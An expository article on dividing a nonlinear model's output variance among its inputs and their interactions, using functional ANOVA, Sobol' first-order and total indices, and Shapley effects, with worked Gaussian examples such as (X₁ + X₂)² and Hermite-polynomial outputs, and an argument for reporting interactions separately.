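# Dividing a nonlinear model's output variance between single inputs and their interactions with Shapley values

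## Explained variance, interactions and the Shapley value

Uncertainty in a model's inputs makes its output vary. Variance-based attribution divides the variance of the output among the inputs to measure how much each one matters. Engineers and scientists know it as part of global sensitivity analysis, and apply it mostly to computer code that is too complex to understand just by reading it. *Sobol' Indices* (Owen, 2016) gives as examples the lift and drag of an aircraft wing, climate projections and the predicted effects of a campaign against malaria. Researchers also use the same mathematics to interpret machine-learning models, as in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026).

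Output variance is easy to divide when the output is a sum of independent contributions, one from each input. The division is harder when the output is the product of two inputs. *Counterfactual Explainability and Analysis of Variance* (Gao and Zhao, 2024) gives the simplest case, in which each input is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability. Knowing either input alone leaves the product equally likely to be +1 or −1, but knowing both determines it. So neither input explains any variance alone, although flipping the sign of either one always flips the sign of the product. Less extreme cases occur in practice. *Global sensitivity indices for nonlinear mathematical models and their Monte Carlo estimates* (Sobol′, 2001) gives the hypothetical example of a model whose inputs are the amounts of two chemical elements and whose output depends mainly on compounds that contain both.

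### Explained variance

The model has output f and random inputs X₁, …, X_d. The output variance is Var(f) = E[(f − E[f])²], where E is the average over the inputs. It is also the mean squared error of always predicting the mean output, E[f], without using any of the inputs.

Now let the forecaster see the inputs in some subset S, written X_S. The best available guess is the conditional mean E[f | X_S], the average of the output over everything still unknown. To see why, call the conditional mean m and let g be any other predictor that uses only X_S. Then

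E[(f − g)²] = E[(f − m)²] + E[(m − g)²].

Expanding the square also produces the cross term 2E[(f − m)(m − g)], which is zero because, once X_S is fixed, m − g is constant and f − m has mean zero. The last term in the equation is never negative, so no g has a smaller expected squared error than m.

Choosing the constant E[f] as g turns this equation into the law of total variance:

Var(f) = E[Var(f | X_S)] + Var(E[f | X_S]).

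The first term on the right is the error that remains when the forecaster knows X_S. The second is therefore the reduction in mean squared error that X_S makes possible, and this is the explained variance of the subset:

v(S) = Var(E[f | X_S]).

A function such as v that assigns a number to every subset of inputs is called a value function. Here, v is zero for the empty subset and equals Var(f) for the full set, provided the inputs determine the output. It never decreases when inputs are added to S, since a forecaster can always ignore them. The forecaster may use any function of X_S; restricting the predictors to a narrower class, such as linear functions, gives a different v.

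### Splitting the output into main effects and interactions

Explained variance assigns a number to each subset of inputs, but it does not separate the inputs' individual effects from their joint effects. The functional ANOVA (analysis of variance) does this by decomposing the function itself. The idea began with farm experiments, and Owen illustrates it with made-up potato yields, in kilograms, for three fertilisers and four varieties.

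| | Variety 1 | Variety 2 | Variety 3 | Variety 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fertiliser 1 | 109.0 | 110.9 | 94.2 | 125.9 |
| Fertiliser 2 | 104.9 | 113.4 | 110.1 | 138.0 |
| Fertiliser 3 | 151.8 | 160.9 | 111.9 | 145.0 |

The average yield is 123.0. Plots with fertiliser 3 average 19.4 more, and plots with variety 3 average 17.6 less. These deviations are main effects. If the two effects only added, fertiliser 3 on variety 3 would yield 123.0 + 19.4 − 17.6 = 124.8. The table has 111.9, and the difference, −12.9, is the interaction in that cell. Repeating the calculation for all twelve cells, weighted equally, gives a variance of about 195 for the fertiliser effects, 129 for the variety effects and 81 for the interactions. These add up to 405, the variance of the yields.

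The same construction works for any function with finite variance, as long as the inputs are independent. It goes up one size of subset at a time:

f₀ = E[f]

f_i(X_i) = E[f | X_i] − f₀

f_ij(X_i, X_j) = E[f | X_i, X_j] − f_i(X_i) − f_j(X_j) − f₀

and so on. At each step one takes the best prediction from a subset and subtracts every term already found for its smaller subsets. The term for the full set mops up whatever is left, so the 2^d terms add up to f exactly. The one-input terms are the main effects and the larger ones are the interactions.

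The variances also add up, because each term averages to zero over any single input it contains, with the others held fixed. For f₁₂, averaging E[f | X₁, X₂] over X₂ gives E[f | X₁], which equals f₀ + f₁. Since f₂ averages to zero, the average of f₁₂ over X₂ is (f₀ + f₁) − f₀ − f₁ − 0 = 0. The result for larger subsets follows by induction on subset size.

Now take the terms for two different subsets and multiply them. Some input belongs to one subset and not to the other. Average the product over that input first. The term without it is a constant in this average, the term with it averages to zero, and so the whole product has mean zero. In other words the terms are orthogonal, or uncorrelated, and the variance of their sum is the sum of their variances. Writing σ²_T for the variance component of a subset T, meaning the variance of its term,

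Var(f) = the sum of σ²_T over all non-empty subsets T,

v(S) = the sum of σ²_T over the non-empty subsets T of S.

By the second line, knowing X_S explains the main effects of the inputs in S and the interactions among them, but no interaction with an input outside S. We can also use this line to calculate interactions from explained variance. For two inputs, σ²₁₂ = v({1,2}) − v({1}) − v({2}) is what the pair explains beyond the sum of what each explains alone. Both lines hold only for independent inputs. With correlated inputs, averaging over one input while the others stay fixed no longer matches the joint distribution, and the terms can overlap.

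*Variance components and generalized Sobol' indices* (Owen, 2012) traces the decomposition from a 1923 study by Fisher and Mackenzie, who worked with finite tables, to Hoeffding and Sobol', who extended it to general functions. Hoeffding's 1948 paper, *A Class of Statistics with Asymptotically Normal Distribution*, studied the variance of certain averages taken over all small groups of observations in a sample. Sobol' reached the same decomposition in 1969 from the theory of numerical integration. By Owen's account, Hoeffding broke the function into pieces, while Sobol' expanded it in orthogonal basis functions and grouped the terms for each subset of inputs.

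Sobol' (1990), in *On sensitivity estimation for nonlinear mathematical models*, then turned the decomposition into a practical measure of sensitivity by proposing a Monte Carlo algorithm for arbitrary groups of inputs. He later called this algorithm the main breakthrough and the indices themselves "more or less evident". The algorithm runs the model twice, with the same values for the inputs in S and fresh random values for all the others. The covariance of the two outputs is v(S), so there is no need to estimate the conditional mean.

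### First-order indices and total effects

Two summaries of an input's importance follow directly. The first-order index of input i is the share of output variance that the input explains alone:

S_i = v({i}) / Var(f).

The total effect is the share of output variance lost when input i is unknown and all the others are known:

T_i = 1 − v(all inputs except i) / Var(f).

S_i includes only the variance from the input's main effect, while T_i also includes the variance from every interaction involving that input. A wide gap between the two is a sign of strong interactions, as Da Veiga (2021) points out in *Kernel-based ANOVA decomposition and Shapley effects*. A large S_i means that learning the input's value would by itself remove much of the output's uncertainty. If T_i is near zero, one can usually set the input to a default value and lose little.

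Neither first-order indices nor total effects divide the variance between the inputs. When the inputs are independent and the model has interactions, the first-order indices add up to less than 1 because they leave the interactions out. The total effects add up to more than 1 because they count an interaction of two inputs twice and one of three inputs three times.

Sobol′ gives a numerical example with eight inputs, each uniform between 0 and 1. The output is the product of eight factors (|4x − 2| + a)/(1 + a), with a = 0 for the first two inputs, which makes them influential, and a = 3 for the other six. The first-order indices are 0.329 for each of the first two inputs and 0.021 for each of the rest. They add up to about 0.78, so interactions account for some 22 percent of the variance, half of it from the interaction between the first two inputs. The total effects are about 0.50 for each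 of the first two inputs and 0.04 for each of the others, and they add up to about 1.24. The two indices put the first input's share of the variance between about a third and a half, but they don't determine its exact value.

### The Shapley value

A rule for dividing the variance comes from cooperative game theory, where the problem is how to share what a team has earned. Lloyd Shapley published the rule in 1953. The form easiest to calculate with appears in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics* (Shapley, 1967). Players join one at a time in random order, with all orders equally likely, and each player receives the average amount by which their arrival raises the team's worth.

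Owen gives an example with three people. Each alone would earn 4 million francs. A and B together would earn 9 million, A and C 10 million, B and C 11 million, and all three 15 million. The three people can join in six orders. C joins first in two of them and adds 4 million each time. C adds 6 million when joining second after A, and 7 million when joining second after B. In the other two orders, C joins last and adds 15 − 9 = 6 million. C's share is the average over the six orders, which is 33/6, or 5.5 million. The same calculation gives A 4.5 million and B 5 million, so the three shares add up to 15 million.

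For attribution, the players are the inputs and a team's worth is v(S). Many orders put the same set S in front of input i, in fact |S|!(d − |S| − 1)! of the d! orders, where |S| is the number of inputs in S. Grouping them gives the usual formula:

φ_i = the sum, over all subsets S without i, of [|S|!(d − |S| − 1)!/d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

With two inputs there are only two orders, so the formula reduces to φ₁ = ½v({1}) + ½(v({1,2}) − v({2})). The first term is half the variance that input 1 explains on its own, and the second is half the additional variance it explains when input 2 is already known.

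Why average over orders, and not do something else? The standard justification is a set of axioms. Owen and Prieur (2016), in *On Shapley value for measuring importance of dependent inputs*, list four:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the worth of the full set.
- Symmetry: two inputs that add the same amount to every subset containing neither of them get equal shares.
- Dummy: an input that adds nothing to any subset gets nothing.
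- Additivity: if one value function is the sum of two others, each input's share under it is the sum of its shares under the two.

Shapley proved that his rule is the only one that satisfies all four axioms. Efficiency holds because the increments in any one order sum to v of the full set minus v of the empty set, as the terms in between cancel. Additivity, the least intuitive of the four, applies to value functions rather than outputs. The explained variance of f + g is generally not the sum of the explained variances of f and g, because the two outputs may be correlated, and the axiom does not require the shares for f + g to equal the sum of the separate shares.

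In 2014, Owen proposed explained variance as the value function for independent inputs. Song, Nelson and Staum (2016), in *Shapley effects for global sensitivity analysis*, extended the analysis to dependent inputs and named the result the Shapley effect. The Shapley effects of all inputs sum to the output variance, and none is negative. For independent inputs, the Shapley effect divides each interaction's variance component equally among the inputs involved, so an input's effect as a share of the variance lies between its first-order index and its total effect.

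### Two Gaussian cases

These quantities are easy to compute by hand when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians, with mean 0 and variance 1. The odd moments, such as E[X] and E[X³], are zero by symmetry. The first two even moments are E[X²] = 1 and E[X⁴] = 3, so Var(X²) = 3 − 1 = 2. A product of two independent inputs has mean zero and Var(X₁X₂) = E[X₁²]E[X₂²] = 1. The variables X₁² and X₁X₂ are uncorrelated because E[X₁³X₂] = E[X₁³]E[X₂] = 0.

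For the output X₁ + X₂, the best prediction from X₁ is X₁ itself, because X₂ averages to zero. This prediction explains 1 of the total variance of 2. For the output X₁X₂, the best prediction from X₁ is X₁E[X₂] = 0, which is the same as the best prediction without any information, so X₁ alone explains none of the variance.

| | X₁ + X₂ | X₁X₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Output variance | 2 | 1 |
| Explained variance of each input alone | 1 | 0 |
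| Variance component of the interaction | 0 | 1 |
| First-order index of each input | 1/2 | 0 |
| Total effect of each input | 1/2 | 1 |
| Shapley effect of each input | 1 | 1/2 |

For the sum, every measure gives each input half of the variance. For the product, the first-order indices give each input none of the variance, the total effects give each input all of it, and the Shapley effects give each input half. The Shapley effects are equal because the first input added always explains none of the variance, the second explains all of it, and each input is second in half of the orders.

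The product is pure interaction only because the inputs have mean zero. If both means are shifted to 1, the inputs can be written as 1 + Z₁ and 1 + Z₂, with Z₁ and Z₂ standard Gaussian. The product is then 1 + Z₁ + Z₂ + Z₁Z₂, whose variance is 3, and the interaction accounts for a third of it. Interaction in this sense depends on both the distribution of the inputs and the model's formula. This is also why main effects dominate in Sobol′'s eight-factor example, even though the model is a pure product: each of its factors has mean 1. An output can also contain both main effects and interactions when all the means are zero. For example, (X₁ + X₂)² has main effects from its two squares and an interaction from its cross term 2X₁X₂.

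## A worked case: the square of a sum of independent Gaussian inputs

One can compute all the indices of (X₁ + X₂)² by hand, and the same steps work for the square of a weighted sum of any number of inputs. The inputs are independent standard Gaussians throughout. If they were correlated, X₁ would carry information about X₂ and the predictions below would change.

### Two equal inputs

Expanding the square gives

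(X₁ + X₂)² = X₁² + X₂² + 2X₁X₂,

which has mean 1 + 1 + 0 = 2. A forecaster who knows only X₁ predicts X₁² + 1, because X₂² averages to 1 and the cross term averages to zero. Subtracting the mean leaves the main effect of X₁, which is X₁² − 1 and has variance 2. The main effect of X₂ is X₂² − 1, also with variance 2. After the mean and both main effects, what remains of the output is 2X₁X₂. This is the interaction, and its variance is 2² × 1 = 4. So

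Var(f) = 2 + 2 + 4 = 8,

and half of the variance is interaction. There is a quick check on the total. X₁ + X₂ is itself Gaussian with variance 2, so the output has the same distribution as 2Z² with Z standard Gaussian, and the variance of 2Z² is 4 × 2 = 8.

The model only adds its inputs and squares the sum, but it has so much interaction because most of X₁'s effect on the output depends on the value of X₂. Suppose X₁ rises from 0 to 1. If X₂ = 3, the output rises from 9 to 16, but if X₂ = −3, it falls from 9 to 4. Someone who doesn't know which case holds expects the average of +7 and −5, a rise of 1, which is the change in X₁².

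Each input has a first-order index of 2/8 = 1/4 and a total effect of (2 + 4)/8 = 3/4. An input adds 2 to the explained variance when it comes first and 8 − 2 = 6 when it comes second. Its Shapley effect is the average of these, 4, which is half of the output variance.

### Any number of inputs, any weights

Now let f = (a₁X₁ + … + a_dX_d)². Let A be the sum of the squared weights, and A_S the same sum over only the inputs in S. The weighted sum of the inputs is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance A, so f has the same distribution as AZ² and Var(f) = 2A².

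To find v(S), split the weighted sum into a part K that the forecaster knows, from the inputs in S, and an unknown part U from all the others. Then f = K² + 2KU + U². Since U has mean 0 and variance A − A_S, the best prediction is

E[f | X_S] = K² + A − A_S.

The constant A − A_S adds no variance. K is Gaussian with variance A_S, so K² has variance 2A_S², and

v(S) / Var(f) = (A_S / A)² = (the sum of p_i over the inputs in S)².

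Here p_i = a_i²/A is the weight share of input i. The weight shares add up to 1, and p_i is also the fraction of variance that input i contributes to the sum before squaring.

A function of a single weighted sum is called a ridge function. Hoyt and Owen (2019) point out in *Mean Dimension of Ridge Functions* that if the inputs are independent standard Gaussians and the squared weights add up to 1, the variance of such a function doesn't depend on the weights or the number of inputs. For the square, the variance is always 2, and the weights only determine how it is divided among the inputs and their interactions.

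All the indices follow from the formula for v(S). For a pair of inputs it gives (p_i + p_j)² = p_i² + p_j² + 2p_ip_j. So the main effect of input i holds a share p_i² of the variance, and the interaction of inputs i and j holds 2p_ip_j. A squared sum contains no product of three different shares, so there are no interactions of three or more inputs. The inputs other than i together explain (1 − p_i)², which makes the total effect

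T_i = 1 − (1 − p_i)² = 2p_i − p_i².

The Shapley effect takes one more step. Let q be the combined weight share of the inputs that come before input i in some order. Adding input i raises the explained share from q² to (q + p_i)², an increase of p_i² + 2p_iq. Any other input comes before i in half of the orders, so the average of q is (1 − p_i)/2, and the average increase is

p_i² + 2p_i(1 − p_i)/2 = p_i.

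Each input's Shapley share therefore equals its weight share. Squaring the sum introduces interactions, but the Shapley shares are the same as for the plain sum, which has no interactions.

The result agrees with a general rule in *Computing Shapley Effects for Sensitivity Analysis* (Plischke, Rabitti and Borgonovo, 2020). When the inputs are independent and no interaction involves more than two of them, an input's Shapley share is the average of its first-order index and its total effect. Here, the average of p_i² and 2p_i − p_i² is p_i. To test whether a model has no interactions of more than two inputs, they check that all its first-order indices and total effects together sum to 2. An interaction of three inputs is counted three times in this sum, which makes it greater than 2. In Sobol′'s eight-factor product the sum is about 2.02, so interactions of three or more inputs can hold at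 most about 2 percent of its variance.

With d equal weights, every p_i is 1/d. Each of the d main effects has a share of 1/d², so together they account for 1/d of the variance. The interactions hold the remaining (d − 1)/d, which is 50 percent for two inputs, 90 percent for ten and 99 percent for a hundred. With ten inputs, the interaction share is split evenly among 45 pairs, so each pair has only 2 percent of the variance. Each input has a first-order index of 0.01, a total effect of 0.19 and a Shapley share of 0.1. Knowing five of the ten inputs explains only a quarter of the variance, and knowing nine explains 81 percent.

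### Unequal weights: (2X₁ + X₂)²

When the weights are 2 and 1, the squared weights are 4 and 1, so the weight shares are 0.8 and 0.2. The output expands to 4X₁² + X₂² + 4X₁X₂, which has mean 5 and variance 2 × 5² = 50.

| Term | Variance component | Share of output variance |
|---|---|---|
| Main effect of X₁: 4(X₁² − 1) | 32 | 0.64 |
| Main effect of X₂: X₂² − 1 | 2 | 0.04 |
| Interaction: 4X₁X₂ | 16 | 0.32 |
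| Sum | 50 | 1 |

| | X₁ | X₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order index | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| Total effect | 0.96 | 0.36 | 1.32 |
| Shapley share | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

X₁ is 16 times as important as X₂ by first-order indices, 4 times as important by Shapley shares, and less than 3 times as important by total effects. The variance components are the same in each case, and the ratios differ only because the three measures treat the 16 units of interaction differently.

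Each input's Shapley share is the average variance it adds over the two possible orders. If X₁ comes first, it adds 32 and X₂ then adds 18. If X₂ comes first, it adds 2 and X₁ then adds 48. The shares are therefore 40 for X₁ and 10 for X₂. For two inputs, Owen and Prieur rearrange the Shapley formula so that it needs only the difference between the first-order indices, so the share of X₁ is ½(1 + 0.64 − 0.04) = 0.8 of the total variance.

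Each input receives half of the interaction, 8 units, which makes up a fifth of the 40-unit Shapley effect of X₁ and four fifths of the 10-unit effect of X₂. An input's Shapley effect can also come entirely from interactions, as it does for X₃ in the Ishigami function, sin(X₁)(1 + X₃⁴/10) + 7 sin²(X₂). Plischke and colleagues test their algorithm on this function, a standard benchmark with inputs uniform between −π and π. Since sin(X₁) averages to zero, X₃ has no main effect. Its interaction with X₁ accounts for 24.4 percent of the variance, and its Shapley share is half of that, 12.2 percent.

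### Adding a constant to the sum

The figure of one half for two equal inputs depends on the sum having mean zero. Add a constant m before squaring:

(X₁ + X₂ + m)² = (X₁ + X₂)² + 2mX₁ + 2mX₂ + m².

The last term is a constant and adds no variance. The term 2mX₁ involves X₁ alone, so it joins the main effect of X₁, which becomes X₁² − 1 + 2mX₁. Because X₁² and X₁ are uncorrelated, the variance of this main effect is 2 + 4m². The main effect of X₂ grows by the same amount. The interaction is still 2X₁X₂, with variance 4, and the output variance is now 8 + 8m². The interaction's share is therefore

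4 / (8 + 8m²) = 1 / (2(1 + m²)).

| m | Main effects together | Interaction | Output variance | Interaction share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| 1 | 12 | 4 | 16 | 25% |
| 2 | 36 | 4 | 40 | 10% |

The interaction share falls only because the rest of the variance grows. The slope of the output in X₂ is 2(X₁ + X₂ + m), so raising X₁ by one unit adds 2 to the slope whatever the value of m, and the inputs modify each other's effects as much as before. But the average slope is 2m. At m = 0 it is zero, and if neither input is known, a small increase in X₂ is as likely to lower the output as to raise it. At m = 2 the shifted sum X₁ + X₂ + m is positive about 92 percent of the time, so a small increase in either input usually raises the output. A parabola is nearly straight far from its lowest point, and a straight-line function of a sum has no interaction.

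As with the product X₁X₂, the interaction share depends on the inputs' means as well as the formula. Giving each input a mean of 1 instead of 0 has the same effect as setting m = 2. The same model could therefore have interaction shares of 50 percent and 10 percent in two populations with the same input variances, although the interaction's variance component is 4 in both. Anyone comparing interaction shares between data sets needs to know the inputs' means.

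The Shapley shares do not move at all. For general weights, the explained variance of a subset becomes

v(S) = 2A_S² + 4m²A_S.

The first part is the value function of the unshifted square, and the second is 4m² times the value function of the plain sum. Input i receives a fraction p_i of each part and therefore, by the additivity axiom, of the total. For example, the variance of (2X₁ + X₂ + 1)² is 70, with main effects of 48 and 6. The interaction is still 16, but its share of the variance falls from 32 to 23 percent. The Shapley effects are 48 + 8 = 56 and 6 + 8 = 14, still 80 and 20 percent, while the first-order indices rise to 0.69 and 0.09 and the total effects fall to 0.91 and 0.31.

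### Higher powers and Hermite polynomials

Powers above the second can produce interactions of three or more inputs, and they break the match between Shapley shares and weight shares. The convenient tool here is the Hermite polynomials, a sequence with one polynomial of each degree. After the constant H₀ = 1, the first few are

H₁(z) = z

H₂(z) = z² − 1

H₃(z) = z³ − 3z

H₄(z) = z⁴ − 6z² + 3.

For a standard Gaussian Z and k of at least 1, H_k(Z) has mean zero and variance k!, and Hermite polynomials of different degrees are uncorrelated. Plain powers of Z can be correlated. For example, the covariance of Z³ and Z is E[Z⁴] = 3, which the −3z term in H₃ removes. The earlier main effect X₁² − 1 is H₂(X₁).

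Let the output be H_k(Z), where Z is now the weighted sum divided by its standard deviation, and let r be the combined weight share of the inputs in S. Then Z = √r W + √(1 − r) V, where W is the known part of the sum and V the unknown part, both rescaled to variance 1. For k = 3, averaging over V gives

E[Z³ | X_S] = r^(3/2) W³ + 3√r(1 − r)W.

Subtracting 3E[Z | X_S] = 3√r W leaves r^(3/2)(W³ − 3W), which is r^(3/2) H₃(W). The prediction is the same polynomial in the known part of the sum, only shrunk. Other degrees behave in the same way. *Reduction From Non-Unique Games To Boolean Unique Games* (2020), a paper in theoretical computer science, uses the general rule: replacing z by ρz plus independent Gaussian noise of variance 1 − ρ², and averaging over the noise, multiplies a term of degree k by ρ^k. Here ρ is √r, so the prediction is r^(k/2) H_k(W). Its variance is r^k × k!, and therefore

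v(S) / Var(f) = (the sum of p_i over the inputs in S)^k.

Sobol's two-run method gives the same formula. If two runs share the inputs in S and use independent draws of the others, their rescaled sums have correlation r. The covariance of H_k at two standard Gaussians with correlation r is k! r^k, a standard result that appears as a lemma in *Sojourn measures of Student and Fisher–Snedecor random fields* by Leonenko and Olenko (2013).

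The case k = 1 gives the plain sum and k = 2 gives the square, apart from a constant and a scale factor. The table uses weight shares of 0.8 and 0.2 and continues to higher degrees. Each pair of numbers is for X₁ and X₂.

| Degree k | First-order indices | Interaction share | Total effects | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0 | 0.800, 0.200 | 0.800, 0.200 |
| 2 | 0.640, 0.040 | 0.320 | 0.960, 0.360 | 0.800, 0.200 |
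| 3 | 0.512, 0.008 | 0.480 | 0.992, 0.488 | 0.752, 0.248 |
| 4 | 0.410, 0.002 | 0.589 | 0.998, 0.590 | 0.704, 0.296 |
| 10 | 0.107, 0.000 | 0.893 | 1.000, 0.893 | 0.554, 0.446 |

At degree 3, the Shapley share of X₁ is ½(1 + 0.8³ − 0.2³) = 0.752, down from 0.8. As the degree rises, the interaction comes to account for nearly all of the variance, and the Shapley shares approach one half each, even though one weight is twice the other.

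To see what goes wrong at degree 3, expand the polynomial with the summation theorem that Leonenko and Olenko use, which turns a Hermite polynomial of a weighted sum into products of Hermite polynomials of the single inputs. With weights a₁ and a₂ whose squares are 0.8 and 0.2,

H₃(Z) = a₁³H₃(X₁) + 3a₁²a₂H₂(X₁)X₂ + 3a₁a₂²X₁H₂(X₂) + a₂³H₃(X₂).

The four terms are uncorrelated and account for 0.512, 0.384, 0.096 and 0.008 of the variance. These are also binomial probabilities. If we draw one of the two inputs at random three times, choosing X₁ with probability 0.8 each time, they are the chances of drawing X₁ three times, twice, once and never. The same interpretation holds for any degree and any number of inputs. With k draws, v(S) is the probability that every draw picks an input in S, and the total effect of an input is the probability of drawing it at least once.

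The two middle terms together make up the interaction, 0.480, and the Shapley value gives each input half of it, even though the larger middle term has X₁ to the second degree and X₂ only to the first. Dividing each term in proportion to degree would instead give X₁ two thirds of 0.384 and one third of 0.096. Its share would then be 0.512 + 0.256 + 0.032 = 0.8, which is again its weight share. At degree 2 the only kind of mixed term is X_iX_j, in which both inputs have degree 1, so dividing it equally and dividing it by degree give the same result. Beyond degree 2, Shapley shares still match weight shares when all the weights are equal, but only because symmetry then gives every input 1/d.

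### Outputs that mix several degrees

Every finite-variance function of Z is a finite or infinite sum of Hermite polynomials. Let w_k be the fraction of the output variance that comes from degree k. Different degrees stay uncorrelated after averaging over the unknown inputs, so the share of the variance that S explains is the sum of w_k r^k over all k.

A higher power does not always bring more interaction. The cube of a standard Gaussian Z is Z³ = H₃(Z) + 3Z, so its variance of 15 consists of 6 from degree 3 and 9 from degree 1. The interaction share for (2X₁ + X₂)³ is therefore 0.4 × 0.48, or about 19 percent, compared with 32 percent for the square. The share is lower because the cube rises with the sum, which gives it a large linear part that the square lacks.

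Owen and Prieur derive the Shapley shares for exp(β₁X₁ + β₂X₂), whose power series has terms of every degree. For exp(2X₁ + X₂), their formula gives X₁ a share of 0.676, and the interaction share is 0.62. Adding a constant inside the exponential multiplies the output by a fixed factor, so the shares don't change. The shares for the square depend on m, but this is not true of nonlinear functions in general.

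Most models are not functions of a single weighted sum, but analysts can calculate their variance components in a similar way by using products of polynomials in the single inputs. This method is called polynomial chaos expansion. Ruess (2024), in *Fairness Analysis with Shapley-Owen Effects*, lists the polynomials that suit each type of input, such as Hermite polynomials for Gaussian inputs and Legendre polynomials for uniform ones. After each polynomial is rescaled to variance 1, the variance component of a subset is the sum of the squared coefficients of the polynomials that contain exactly those inputs. For (2X₁ + X₂)² the squared coefficients are 32, 2 and 16, as in the table above. Once the coefficients are known, the indices need no further runs of the model, as *Analytical Extraction of Conditional Sobol' Indices via Basis Decomposition of Polynomial Chaos* (2026) notes, and Ruess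 obtains the Shapley effects from the same coefficients.

In practice the expansion has to stop after finitely many terms, and the variance of the omitted terms is the output variance minus the sum of the squared coefficients kept. Stopping at degree 2 loses nothing for the square, but for exp(2X₁ + X₂), degrees 1 and 2 account for only 12 percent of the variance, and degrees 1 to 5 for 61 percent.

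The mixture formula also puts the 99 percent interaction share for a hundred equal inputs in perspective. With d equal weights, the main effects together hold

w₁ + w₂/d + w₃/d² + …

of the variance. When d is large, almost nothing but w₁ is left, the share that a straight line in Z can account for. The square of a centred sum has w₁ = 0, which is why its main effects nearly vanish. Compare the function max(Z, 0), which is zero for negative sums and equal to the sum otherwise. The best straight line through it has slope ½ and so a variance of 0.25, out of an output variance of about 0.34. However many small inputs the sum has, main effects hold at least 73 percent of the variance. For a step function that jumps from 0 to 1 at Z = 0, the figure is 64 percent.

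Interactions can involve many inputs even when their share of the variance is small. Hoyt and Owen study the mean dimension of such functions, which is the average number of inputs in a functional ANOVA term, weighted by the term's variance component. For the square with d equal weights, the mean dimension is 2 − 1/d, so it never reaches 2. For max(Z, 0), they computed about 1.47 with more than 130 million equally weighted inputs. For the step function, it grows in proportion to √d. Most of the step function's variance lies in main effects, but its interactions involve more and more inputs as d increases. The square's variance comes almost entirely from interactions, all of them between pairs.

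## The case for reporting interactions separately

The models X₁ + X₂, (X₁ + X₂)² and X₁X₂ have the same Shapley shares when the inputs are independent standard Gaussians: one half for each input. But learning only X₁ would remove, on average, half the variance of the sum, a quarter of the variance of the square and none of the variance of the product. A single score per input does not show whether the input acts alone or only through interactions. Critics of single scores therefore want interactions reported separately.

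MacLeod, Nitishinskaya and Shlegeris, who studied the question mostly at the AI safety lab Redwood Research, warn, "If you aren't measuring interactions, notice that you are assuming they are 0". Ruess takes a legal example from Crenshaw, in which a court dismissed a discrimination suit by Black women because the employer had hired women during the years in question, although all of those women were white. A check on sex alone missed the problem, so Ruess wants fairness measures to cover pairs of attributes as well as single ones.

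Shapley values for single predictions, which machine-learning practitioners call SHAP values, have the same weakness. Here the value of a subset is the expected output given the actual values of its inputs. For (X₁ + X₂)² at X₁ = 2 and X₂ = −1.5, the output is 0.25, which is 1.75 below its mean of 2. The main effect of X₁ is 2² − 1 = 3, that of X₂ is 1.25, and the interaction 2X₁X₂ is −6. Each input gets its main effect and half of the interaction, so X₁ scores 3 − 3 = 0 and X₂ scores 1.25 − 3 = −1.75. The two large effects of X₁ cancel, which gives it the same score as an input that does nothing.

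*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) uses the function x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂. If the inputs are independent with mean zero, the first input's score is x₁(1 + x₂), which is zero whenever x₂ = −1, however large x₁ is. The paper concludes that when features are correlated, local explanations have no meaningful interpretation unless they specify every interaction. The example supports a weaker claim, that very different combinations of effects can produce the same score.

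### The first-order index next to the total effect

Engineers usually report interactions with two numbers per input, the first-order index S_i and the total effect T_i. Saltelli, Albrecht and colleagues (2017), in *A new sample-based algorithms to compute the total sensitivity index*, recommend computing both for every input. They call this a "parsimonious description" that still shows the analyst which inputs act additively, since the gap T_i − S_i comes entirely from interactions. According to *Variance-based global sensitivity analysis of numerical models using R* (2022), sensitivity studies in practice consider only these two indices. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) applies the same pair to machine-learning models, treating S_i as an input's intrinsic impact and T_i as its relational impact.

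The sums of the indices show whether a model has interactions at all. Let |T| be the number of inputs in a subset T. With independent inputs,

sum of S_i = (the sum of σ²_T over subsets with |T| = 1) / Var(f) ≤ 1,

sum of T_i = (the sum of |T| σ²_T over all non-empty subsets) / Var(f) ≥ 1.

The second sum is the mean dimension of the function. Both sums are exactly 1 only if there are no interactions. *Demonstration of the Relationship between Sensitivity and Identifiability for Inverse Uncertainty Quantification* (2018) gives the rule of thumb that interactions are negligible if either sum is close to 1. The gaps should not be added up, because that can count the same interaction more than once. For (2X₁ + X₂)², each input has a gap of 0.32, and both gaps refer to the same interaction.

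Total effects are also fairly cheap to estimate. One runs the model, redraws only input i and runs the model again. Half the mean squared difference between the two outputs is the variance lost when i is unknown. For (X₁ + X₂)², with X₁′ as the new draw, the difference is

(X₁ − X₁′)(X₁ + X₁′ + 2X₂).

The two factors are independent, with mean zero and variances of 2 and 6. The mean squared difference is therefore 12. Half of that is 6, which is three quarters of the output variance of 8. For k inputs and N starting points, the procedure takes N(k + 1) runs.

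Most modellers use a simpler method, changing one input at a time from a fixed starting point. Saltelli and colleagues cite a survey in which 4 of every 100 modelling papers with a sensitivity analysis in 2014 used a global method. Changing one input at a time in (X₁ + X₂)², starting from X₁ = X₂ = 0, shows the squares X₁² and X₂² but not the cross term 2X₁X₂, because the two inputs never change together.

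An input's first-order index and total effect still don't show which other inputs it interacts with. In X₁X₂ + X₃X₄, every input has a first-order index of 0 and a total effect of ½. The same is true in X₁X₃ + X₂X₄, where the inputs are paired differently. Telling these two models apart requires an interaction index for each pair of inputs.

### Interactions at a single input point

MacLeod and his co-authors wanted to measure how a neural network's inputs or internal components act together on a particular example. In their basic experiment, they replace one part's value with a random draw and record how the output changes. *Generalized Wick Decompositions* (2023) sets out the mathematics, building up the output one subset of inputs at a time, much as the functional ANOVA does.

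Their worked example is f(x, y) = xy, evaluated at x₀ and y₀. Let a be the mean of X and b the mean of Y. The starting point is the average output, E[XY]. Knowing x₀ while y takes its average value adds b(x₀ − a), and knowing y₀ while x takes its average value adds a(y₀ − b). The interaction is the remainder:

x₀y₀ − E[XY] − b(x₀ − a) − a(y₀ − b) = (x₀ − a)(y₀ − b) − Cov(X, Y).

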